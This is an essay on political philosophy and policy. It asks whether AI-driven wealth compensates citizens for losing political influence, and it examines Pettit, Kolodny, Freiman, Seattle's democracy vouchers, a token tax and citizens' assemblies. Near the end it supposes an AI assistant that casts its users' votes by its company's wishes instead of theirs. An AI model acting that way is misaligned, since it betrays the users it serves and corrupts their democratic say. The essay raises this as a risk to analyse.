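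Constant thought that this change made sense. An ancient citizen could see that his vote mattered, and his pride in it made up for much private hardship. A modern citizen is one of millions and almost never sees his vote have any effect. He has no slaves to do his work while he debates, and he has many more private pleasures to lose. If he sacrificed his independence for political power, Constant said, he "would give more to obtain less". Growth driven by AI would add to those private pleasures. It would also give people whose work was automated as much time for politics as any Athenian citizen had.

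Constant still thought people needed political liberty, which he called the guarantee of individual liberty. He feared that modern people, absorbed in their own affairs, would give up their share of power too easily, and that rulers would encourage this by promising to make them happy. He wanted citizens to watch their representatives as sensible rich landowners watch the stewards who run their estates, and to be able to dismiss them. He also thought that taking part in politics developed people's abilities, which a higher income does not do by itself.

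Constant's guarantee doesn't require equal power. In 1819 France gave the vote to only about 100,000 rich men out of 30 million people, and he accepted property qualifications for voting. If influence matters only as a guarantee, citizens can lose some of it and still be protected, as long as they can remove a government that abuses them.

Constant was also optimistic that property was safe from rulers. He thought commerce had made wealth so easy to move that rulers could hardly seize it, and that governments that borrowed money had to keep their lenders' trust. His argument depends on citizens having leverage over the government, which AI could weaken. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less need to borrow from its citizens, and it can freeze a bank account far more easily than an official in 1819 could find a merchant's gold.

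### A kind master

Pettit thinks that influence is more than a form of protection, and that people without it would lose something even under rulers who were certain to behave well. He belongs to the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and holds that a slave is unfree however kind the master is. By *domination*, he means that someone else can interfere in your choices more or less at will. For example, an employer might have the power to fire a worker for her political opinions but let her speak anyway. She can say what she likes, but only with the employer's permission. She has less to fear if the employer is unlikely to fire her, but Pettit thinks that she still has a complaint about the employer's power.

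He limits the complaint to choices that are important for living well in a society, such as speaking, moving house or making contracts. He thinks people have enough protection when they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He also wants citizens to constrain the state together, in a way that protects each of them, which is different from keeping a particular share of influence. Citizens whose share fell from 60 to 25 percent might still constrain the state if they kept an effective veto. But if nothing could stop the state from taking their fortunes, they would be living by its permission, even if it never took anything.

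Pettit accepts that people can be unfree in this way without knowing it. Someone who cares only about how her life actually goes will find it hard to see what she has lost, and may not give up much wealth to avoid it. The complaint is more persuasive given that governments change hands and AI companies change owners, but that is again a worry about what will probably happen. On Pettit's view, it matters why an AI system is harmless. A system that nobody can stop is still a master, even if it treats people well, while one that people can correct or switch off is under their control.

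### Becoming somebody's inferior

Niko Kolodny (2023) traces much of our political thinking to a different complaint, about some people standing above or below others. Someone can be your inferior because you have power over her, or because you have more power than she does over other people. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) describes a society where drivers pick up white hitchhikers but never Black ones. Refusing a lift does not seem to interfere with anyone's choices, but refusing only Black hitchhikers gives white people an advantage that Black people lack.

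As Pettit explains, Kolodny considers such inequalities less serious when they are brief, limited or easy to escape. State power is none of these, so Kolodny looks for other ways to keep it from making officials the superiors of everyone else. One is to give all citizens an equal opportunity to influence the state's decisions, so that nobody can say she is subordinate to someone who had more influence than she did. On this view, a rising salary does not compensate a teacher if the owners of AI companies have far more say than she does over the laws she must obey.

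But Kolodny also holds that only natural individuals can be each other's superiors or inferiors. Citizens who lost influence to the owners of a company could complain of inferiority, but if all humans equally lost influence to AI systems that nobody controlled, no human would have become another's inferior. So inferiority can be only part of what is wrong with the future Kulveit and colleagues describe. Pettit's view handles the AI case better because the dominating agent need not be a natural person.

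Philosophers also disagree about whether equal status requires equal power. Viehoff (2019), in *Power and Equality*, points out that people who think it does tend to draw on two different ideals, a society without castes and a friendship between equals. Friends need roughly equal power, and something is wrong if one of them always chooses the holiday because she pays for it. A society without castes can have unequal power, as long as the justification for it is compatible with everyone's equal moral worth. We obey judges, for example, without belonging to a lower caste. Viehoff doubts that the standards of friendship apply to millions of strangers. *Democracy and Social Equality* similarly argues that political inequality is at best contingently related to social inequality.

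The philosopher Jason Brennan compares the vote to a red scarf. If a government gave red scarves to everyone except gay people, and people treated the scarf as a badge of membership, going without one would be humiliating. But the fault would lie with the custom of treating it as a badge, which people could drop. In *Political Liberties and Social Equality*, González-Ricoy and Queralt (2018) reply that a vote, unlike a scarf, carries power over final decisions that the state enforces and nobody can easily escape.

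They add that this power matters even to people who don't use it. Spanish anarchists traditionally despised elections, but in 1936 they voted in large numbers and helped the left-wing Popular Front win. If they had earlier sold their votes for a comfortable income, they could not have done this.

### Wants that money can satisfy

How well wealth makes up for lost influence depends on what people want. A fixed amount of money can buy one person a warm house, good medical care and a yearly holiday, but not a country that keeps human judges in its courts. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* addresses wants of the second kind. It focuses less on inequality between people than on humanity's collective position, human agency and the potential for social change.

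In an earlier example, citizens' wealth doubled from 60 to 120 while their share of influence fell from 60 to 25 percent. Suppose a wealth of 100 would pay for everything they want privately, and their share of influence determines how much they get of what they want for society as a whole. Before the growth, they get 60 percent of both. Afterwards, they get everything they want privately but only 25 percent of what they want for society. If the same growth happens again, their wealth rises to 240 and their share of influence falls to 7 percent. The table shows how satisfied they are overall, depending on how much they care about society.

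| Weight on society as a whole | Before | After one round of growth | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| A quarter | 60% | 81% | 77% |
| Half | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Three quarters | 60% | 44% | 30% |

Citizens who care equally about wealth and influence gain slightly from the first round of growth, but after the second they are worse off than when they started. The second round benefits nobody in the table, because citizens could already afford all the private goods they wanted. A poor country therefore has more to gain than a rich one from giving up influence for wealth.

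People's wants may not stop at 100. If AI makes it possible to buy an extra century of healthy life, people will have new uses for money. They may also get what they want for society without having any influence, if the people in charge want the same things. No single voter had much influence to begin with, so she should care mostly about whether people who share her aims lose influence.

Some wants would go unmet even if everyone got richer and nobody's share of wealth changed. Astral Codex Ten summarises an argument that once AI does all the work and gives everyone equally good investment advice, everyone's capital will grow at the same rate, so nobody could move up relative to others by working or starting a business. Someone who wants to live in a society where people can change their position could not buy that with her growing investments.

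### Enough of a say

In the table, enough wealth can always make up for too little influence, and vice versa. The philosophers who imagined Ann and Ben dividing a cake reject this. They ask only that everyone has *enough* of a say, but they treat influence and wellbeing as separate requirements, each with its own threshold. Having far more wellbeing than a person needs therefore does not make up for having too little say.

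They prefer this standard to equality partly because equality is easy to satisfy. If nobody has a vote, everyone has an equal say. A society in which AI systems made every decision and no human had any influence would meet the standard of equality among humans, but it would not give any of them enough influence.

They also compare giving one random person a second vote with giving a second vote to everyone except that person. Someone who cares only about equality might consider the two equally bad. Leaving one person out seems worse, and they attribute this to her clearly having too little say.

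Their standard implies that if a democracy keeps adding voters, each person's vote may eventually count for so little that nobody has enough of a say. They accept this awkward consequence. There may therefore be a limit to how large a democracy should become, and a society that gave votes to AI systems could reach it quickly.

It is hard to say how much influence is enough. These philosophers think citizens need a roughly equal say. By that standard, citizens with 25 percent of the influence would probably have too little if a few AI owners had the rest. Someone like Constant would set a lower threshold, requiring only that citizens can still dismiss the government.

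The claim that wellbeing cannot compensate for too little say is about what people are owed, not what they would accept. Migrants who moved to the Gulf states for higher wages evidently thought the move worthwhile even without a vote there. But many had poor alternatives, and they could return to a country where they were citizens. People who accept a bargain can also have a justified complaint about its terms.

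Viehoff offers a useful way to describe this disagreement. If equal power is only a default, to be kept unless there is a good reason to depart from it, making everyone much richer might be such a reason and leave nothing to regret. If equal power is an ideal in its own right, the gain in wealth might still be worth having, but something of value would be lost.

### A rich citizen without a vote and a poor one with it

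Suppose Rita owns several houses but has no vote, and Paul has a vote but can barely pay his rent. If wealth and influence have separate thresholds, neither person's advantage makes up for what they lack. On Pettit's view, Rita lives at the mercy of the state unless somebody else restrains it for her. Paul may live at the mercy of his landlord or employer, which is partly why Pettit supports welfare laws. Kolodny could object that Rita has less say than voters do, but González-Ricoy and Queralt accept that a person without a vote can still stand above many voters because of her money or education.

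Rita may even have more effective power than Paul, because she can pay for campaigns and invite ministers to dinner, much as the firm in the town can influence the council without a vote. To find out whether wealth makes up for lost influence, we have to suppose her money buys her no influence either. Citizens of an automated economy might be in nearly the same position, since they would still have votes but these would change very little.

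If Paul's children were hungry, he would probably be glad to change places with Rita, and it would be hard to blame him. If he had a decent home and a good salary, he would gain less from her houses and give up the same protection. He can also vote with people like him to become less poor, while Rita cannot use her money to get a vote if nobody in government needs her money.

It also matters whether Rita is the only one without a vote. A French banker living in London cannot vote in a British general election, but she has little to fear, because the laws that protect her savings also protect those of millions of voters. She can rely on their influence without having any herself. If everyone with savings like hers lost their influence, none of them could rely on the others.

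## Which measures would protect citizens' share, and which only their income

The French banker in London is safe because millions of voters want the same laws that she does. People who lived on payments from an automated economy would also need something to keep the payments coming. It therefore helps to ask whether a proposal to protect citizens from the effects of AI would change their share of influence, their leverage over the people in charge, or only their income.

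### A monthly payment

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everybody, whether or not they work. In the contest example, citizens end up with 120 in resources and AI owners with 360. If the government takes 100 from the owners and pays it to citizens, citizens have 220 and owners 260, and with *m* = 1 citizens' share of influence rises from 25 to 46 percent. A large basic income could therefore raise citizens' share as well as their income, but only if they put the money into politics as readily as AI owners do. Most would probably spend it on other things, such as rent and holidays. The share would also fall back to 25 percent as soon as the government stopped paying.

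A basic income can give people leverage over employers. A cleaner who has one can turn down a bad job or stay on strike for longer. That helps while employers need cleaners, but once machines do the cleaning, she has nothing to withhold from whoever funds the payment.

Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built with oil revenue. In 2016, after oil income collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, reducing it to $1,022. The state supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend, like other spending, depends on the annual budget. Receiving the dividend gave Alaskans no power over it, but they could still influence it by voting. Walker gave up his campaign for re-election in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising full dividends. In most years since, however, the legislature has paid less than the old formula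 required.

Thomas (2019), in *Edmundson on Neo-Liberalism*, calls it reckless to accept lesser political standing in return for growth. He expects rich people who don't use public pensions or hospitals to press for lower taxes, leaving everyone else with poorer services. Thomas argues for this effect without measuring it, but it seems plausible that AI owners would likewise press to cut a basic income that they pay for and never need.

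### Keeping wealth out of politics

The political philosopher Michael Walzer thought that inequality does the most harm when it spreads from one part of life to another. As Freiman explains this view, it is fine for the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain to be richer than his spectators, but not for him to use his wealth to lobby for public spending on a new arena instead of new schools. Walzer wanted to keep these *spheres* separate, so that money could buy cars and boats but not laws. Under such a separation, AI owners could grow as rich as they liked without reducing citizens' share of influence.

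In the contest model, a strict spending limit comes closest to protecting citizens' share. If neither side may spend more than 100, citizens' spending falls from 120 to 100 and the owners' from 360 to 100, so each side has half the influence however much the economy grows. But it is difficult to cover every route to influence. Thomas lists several, including owning the media, swamping rival messages, funding candidates and running for office. An AI company has another, because millions of people may get their political information from its product.

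The law can also block measures that would protect citizens' share of influence. Britain limits what parties spend on general elections, but in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the US Supreme Court struck down mandatory limits on campaign spending. The same decision upheld limits on donations to candidates and allowed public funding for candidates who agree to spend less, so Thomas goes too far in writing that American courts have since ruled out any attempt to guarantee the fair value of political liberties.

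### Seattle's vouchers

Seattle has used that opening in regular elections since 2017 by sending residents four $25 vouchers to give to candidates for local office. Candidates who take them accept limits on donations and spending. In *Does Public Campaign Funding Crowd Out Private Donation Activity?*, Griffith and Noonen compared Seattle's council elections with those in other cities in Washington and California and estimated that vouchers raised total contributions by about 62 to 100 percent in the first two elections. The University of Washington's *Seattle democracy vouchers increase donations, number of candidates in city elections* (2022) also reports many more small donations.

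The 2025 figures come from the city commission that runs the programme. Barnett, Grow and colleagues (2026), in *2025 Election Report*, count 15,031 contributors to citywide council races, up from 4,570 in 2015. The proportion giving less than $100 rose from 42 to 65 percent, while the proportion living outside Seattle fell from 32 to 4 percent. In one race, the incumbent, Sara Nelson, raised $621,000 from 1,975 contributors without using vouchers. Her challenger, Dionne Foster, raised $582,000 from 6,497 contributors, mostly in vouchers, and won with 63 percent of the vote. Foster did not need rich donors to compete, though one race can't show that vouchers decide elections.

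Most Seattle residents don't use their vouchers. According to the Seattle Ethics and Elections Commission's *Democracy Voucher Program 2025 Annual Report*, 45,773 people returned vouchers in 2025, about one for every eleven packets the city mailed. Candidates received $3.7 million of the $9 million available. Participation is still far higher than it was before vouchers. Only 1.7 percent of adults donated in 2015, according to Bolts' *Seattle Renews Its Unique Approach to Public Campaign Financing*. But voucher users still tend to be older, whiter and richer than non-users.

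The programme also does nothing to limit groups that spend independently of candidates. These groups have grown, according to the commission's figures for citywide races in mayoral election years.

| Year | Given to candidates, including vouchers | Spent by outside groups | Outside groups' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $3.3 million | $0.6 million | 14% |
| 2017 | $4.4 million | $1.3 million | 22% |
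| 2021 | $7.0 million | $3.5 million | 33% |
| 2025 | $5.5 million | $3.4 million | 38% |

Critics say the vouchers have pushed money out of official campaigns and into outside spending. Sightline (2025), a think tank that helped design the programme, replies that outside spending has risen in many American cities, in some much faster than in Seattle. That weakens the criticism, but the vouchers evidently did not stop the rise in Seattle.

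To protect citizens' share, vouchers would need to grow with the owners' fortunes, but Seattle's are still worth $25 each. Suppose vouchers add 240 to citizens' 120 in the contest example, which matches the owners' 360. If the vouchers stay at 240 while citizens' own resources double again and the owners' grow ninefold, citizens have 480 in total and the owners have 3,240. Citizens' share drops from 50 to 13 percent.

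Vouchers therefore raise citizens' share of campaign money, though nobody has shown how much they change policy. They give citizens no new leverage, but the people who receive them also decide whether the programme continues. Seattle pays for its vouchers with a property tax, which voters renewed in 2025 with 59 percent in favour.

### When taxes make power worth more

If rules on political money don't stop all of it, a government could also reduce the wealth that money comes from. Queralt and González-Ricoy, in *The Ballot and the Wallet*, read Rawls as calling for both measures. *A Neo-Republican Argument for Limitarianism* goes further by arguing for a cap on personal wealth, on the grounds that formal constraints do too little to contain the influence of the very rich.

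Freiman objected in 2012 that such policies reduce people's means of capturing political power but increase their motive. If officials can tax someone *n* dollars, control over those officials is worth *n* dollars to her. If they can tax her 2*n*, spending 1.5*n* on lobbyists becomes worthwhile. Freiman compares this to a bar where staff give free drinks to customers who tip well. Nobody would tip seven dollars for a free five-dollar drink, but many would if the drink cost ten, so an owner who wants to end the practice should not start by raising prices.

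Freiman also argues that high taxes make ordinary business less rewarding, so ambitious people may turn to seeking political favours instead. A pollution tax penalises polluters, but a tax on high incomes falls on people who obey the rules and spares those who successfully lobby for exemptions. He does not claim that this added motive to seek favours always outweighs the effect of having less money to seek them with, and he leaves that question to social scientists.

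One reply is that a tax also gives its beneficiaries a reason to compete for influence. Suppose a tax would take $10 million a year from the firm and give it to the town's residents. Each side has $10 million at stake, so with *m* = 1 each spends $2.5 million on the contest and has an even chance of winning. Doubling the tax doubles both sides' spending but leaves the chances even. Freiman is right that spending on the contest rises, but the firm's share of influence does not.

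His objection is stronger if the residents can't organise. Suppose they can raise only $1 million. The firm does best by spending about $2.2 million to fight the smaller tax and $3.5 million to fight the larger one, so the residents' chance of winning falls from 32 to 22 percent. But the amount they can expect from the tax rises from about $3.2 million to $4.5 million. A higher tax can therefore raise citizens' income while reducing their influence.

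Timmer (2018), in *Defending the Democratic Argument for Limitarianism*, offers two further replies, though to other critics. The first is that with limits on wealth, everyone would give up about as much to make the same political donation. Without limits, a $100,000 donation takes a tenth of a millionaire's fortune but only a ten-thousandth of a billionaire's. The second is that people with similar wealth have more similar interests, so those who spend on politics are more likely to want what other citizens want. Both replies concern a society that has already narrowed the wealth gap, but Freiman's problem arises earlier, while the rich still have their fortunes and a reason to protect them.

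A government might reduce that problem with a tax scheme that Timmer discusses, named after the Italian philosopher Eugenio Rignano. It taxes an inheritance more heavily each time it passes to another generation. Someone who builds an AI company could leave most of it to her children, but they could leave much less of it to theirs. The founder has less reason to fight such a tax, though it would take decades to work.

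Another remedy is to punish the capture of power directly. In *Unequivocal Justice*, a review of Freiman's 2017 book, Cohen suggests that citizens could treat officials as referees, with strict rules of their own and massive penalties for corruption. Cohen thinks Freiman would probably answer that the same selfish people would choose the referees. Still, penalties for corruption and limits on donations work like Freiman's pollution tax, because they fall on the people who try to buy influence. Freiman's 2012 article sets campaign finance rules aside, so its argument counts mainly against relying on redistribution alone.

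Freiman has since defended great fortunes more directly. In *Wealth Without Limits*, Flanigan and Freiman (2022) argue that people who run large companies usually answer to the public more than government officials do. Customers and employees can leave a company more easily than a country. But an AI company that needs few employees and sells mostly to other firms would have less to fear from people leaving.

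### Owning the machines

A government could also spread ownership instead of taxing the proceeds. *Republicanism and Property-Owning Democracy* (White, 2016) describes a market economy, favoured by Rawls, in which the state keeps productive assets widely and fairly evenly spread. If AI capital produces most income, its owners will have most of the money to spend on politics, so wide ownership would protect citizens' share of influence as well as their income.

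How much power comes with ownership depends on who casts the votes that shares carry.

| How citizens get AI profits | Who controls the companies | Who could stop the payments |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income paid from taxes | Existing shareholders | The government |
| Shares without votes | Holders of the voting shares | The company's board |
| Shares with votes | Citizens, if they hold enough and vote together | A board that citizens can replace |
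| A public wealth fund | Officials, if the fund holds enough shares | The government |

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, sold only shares without votes when it went public in 2017. Even voting shares may give citizens little influence. If citizens hold 40 percent of an AI company and its founder holds 60, they are in the same position as Ben with his 49 percent of the votes. If the founder instead holds 10 percent and the remaining shares are spread among many investors, citizens could win most votes by acting together. But ten million households with a few shares each would probably leave the voting to a fund manager, who would then have the influence.

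Control of a company affects how it spends money on politics, though it isn't control of the state. Shareholders could elect directors who refuse to fund super PACs, or who publish every meeting with a minister.

Wide ownership may not last if people can sell. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply during severe inflation, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of Russian industry. A ban on selling would have kept ownership widespread for longer, but it would also have stopped hungry families from raising money from an asset they owned.

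A public wealth fund avoids this because no household can sell its part. But a government with a large enough fund needs taxpayers no more than an oil state does, so citizens have less leverage over it. Norway's fund has not had this effect, but Norwegians controlled their government before the oil money arrived and still pay high taxes. Todd Moss, Caroline Lambert and Stephanie Majerowicz proposed in *Oil to Cash* (2015) that poorer oil states pay oil revenue to citizens and then tax some of it back. People would see what the government took and have a reason to ask what it did with the money, but they would have little power to refuse the tax, because officials who run the payments can deduct it first.

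### A tax on AI use

*Position*, the 2026 paper that compares an automated economy to an oil state, proposes a *token tax*. Tokens are the small units of text by which AI companies measure and bill use of their models. With a 10 percent tax, a company that charges a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would apply only to final users, so a firm that buys AI to make something else would not pay it.

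Companies might underreport their tokens, so the paper proposes that the businesses that run the computers check the count. They would first estimate it from outside the model. If that failed, they would charge a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort they would inspect the model's workings. The tax would go to the country where people use the AI, which would help the many countries that have no leading AI company.

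The paper also argues for passing the law soon, while governments still need their citizens. This is a good argument about timing, but it supports some laws better than others. A government that no longer needs its citizens will still want revenue, so it may well keep a tax on AI and stop spending the proceeds on its citizens. Going by the paper's comparison with oil states, a successful tax could even make governments need their citizens less.

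In Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the franchise, poor people could threaten the elite only occasionally, so they did better to demand the vote than a transfer, because the vote still gave them influence after the threat had passed. This suggests that citizens could use the leverage they have now to ask for control over future AI revenue, for example through a rule that only voters can change how it is divided.

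The token tax has one advantage over a tax on AI profits. It falls on final users, so the government's revenue depends on what ordinary people buy, and they could reduce that revenue by buying less. The paper limits its proposal to a stage when humans are still the main consumers. If AI systems later did most of the consuming, people would lose this leverage too.

### Assistants, and rivals with better ones

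AI assistants could help citizens in politics more directly than money would. An assistant might read a 900-page bill overnight, tell a resident which clauses affect her and draft her objection. Page suggests that politicians who expect their claims to be checked instantly may also make fewer dubious ones.

The firm will have assistants too, and perhaps better ones. *Position* mentions research on unequal access to AI agents that distinguishes whether people have an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. Suppose that citizens' assistants make their 120 ten times as effective, while the owners' make their 360 twenty times as effective. Citizens' share is then 1,200 out of 8,400, or 14 percent. That is less than the 25 percent they had before anyone used assistants, but much more than the 1.6 percent they would have if only the owners used them. So citizens should want assistants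 even though the technology lowers their share overall.

Free AI assistants would help citizens catch officials' wrongdoing more than they would help them win arguments, because an opponent's better system matters less when a task has a right answer. If a citizen's assistant finds that a councillor claimed expenses for the same dinner twice, a more capable system can't change that fact. An opponent's better system matters more in persuasion and bargaining.

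Some people want assistants to go further and vote or negotiate for them. Jairo Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo tested part of this idea in 2024 by training language models on Brazilians' opinions about proposals from the 2022 presidential election. The models predicted a person's views on other proposals better than assuming people agree with whatever their side's candidate proposes. But predicting a survey answer is much easier than negotiating for someone, and the participants gained no say over any law.

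Representation also depends on Page's condition that assistants serve their users. Suppose 4,000 of the town's 10,000 voters let one company's assistant vote for them, and in one case out of twenty it follows the company's wishes instead of the user's. The company controls 200 votes. When the other voters tossed coins, a bloc of that size decided about 95 percent of outcomes. Few of the 4,000 would notice a mistake. Using several competing assistants would reduce this danger, unless they all ran on the same model.

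### Assemblies chosen by lot

A town could also reduce the value of campaign money by choosing some decision-makers at random. If it draws 99 of its 10,000 residents to decide about the riverside meadow, everyone has the same chance of a seat, and advertising can't improve it. If 60 percent of residents oppose the depot, about 98 percent of such draws produce a majority against it. If only 52 percent oppose it, that falls to about two thirds of draws, so a lottery is a poor way to settle a close question.

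Members would also have time to study the question, which few voters have. The 99 members gain a great deal of influence over that decision and the other 9,901 people lose theirs, but everyone's expected share stays equal. Queralt and González-Ricoy point out that a lottery doesn't settle whose names, or whose ideas, go into the draw. The firm might also try to influence the experts who brief the members, or the officials who choose the question.

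The best-known example is the Irish assembly of 2016 to 2018, in which 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion. In the referendum that followed, 66 percent of voters agreed. France held a climate convention of 150 citizens in 2019 and 2020, and President Macron promised to put their proposals forward unfiltered. He then rejected some, and the government and parliament weakened many others. The French members were chosen in much the same way as the Irish ones, but the public never voted on their main proposals.

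AI could make such assemblies cheaper to run. In an experiment that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, a language model used the opinions of people in small groups to write statements that the whole group might accept. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. The firm would have good reason to want its own model in that role, since writing a group's shared statement gives some influence over its content.
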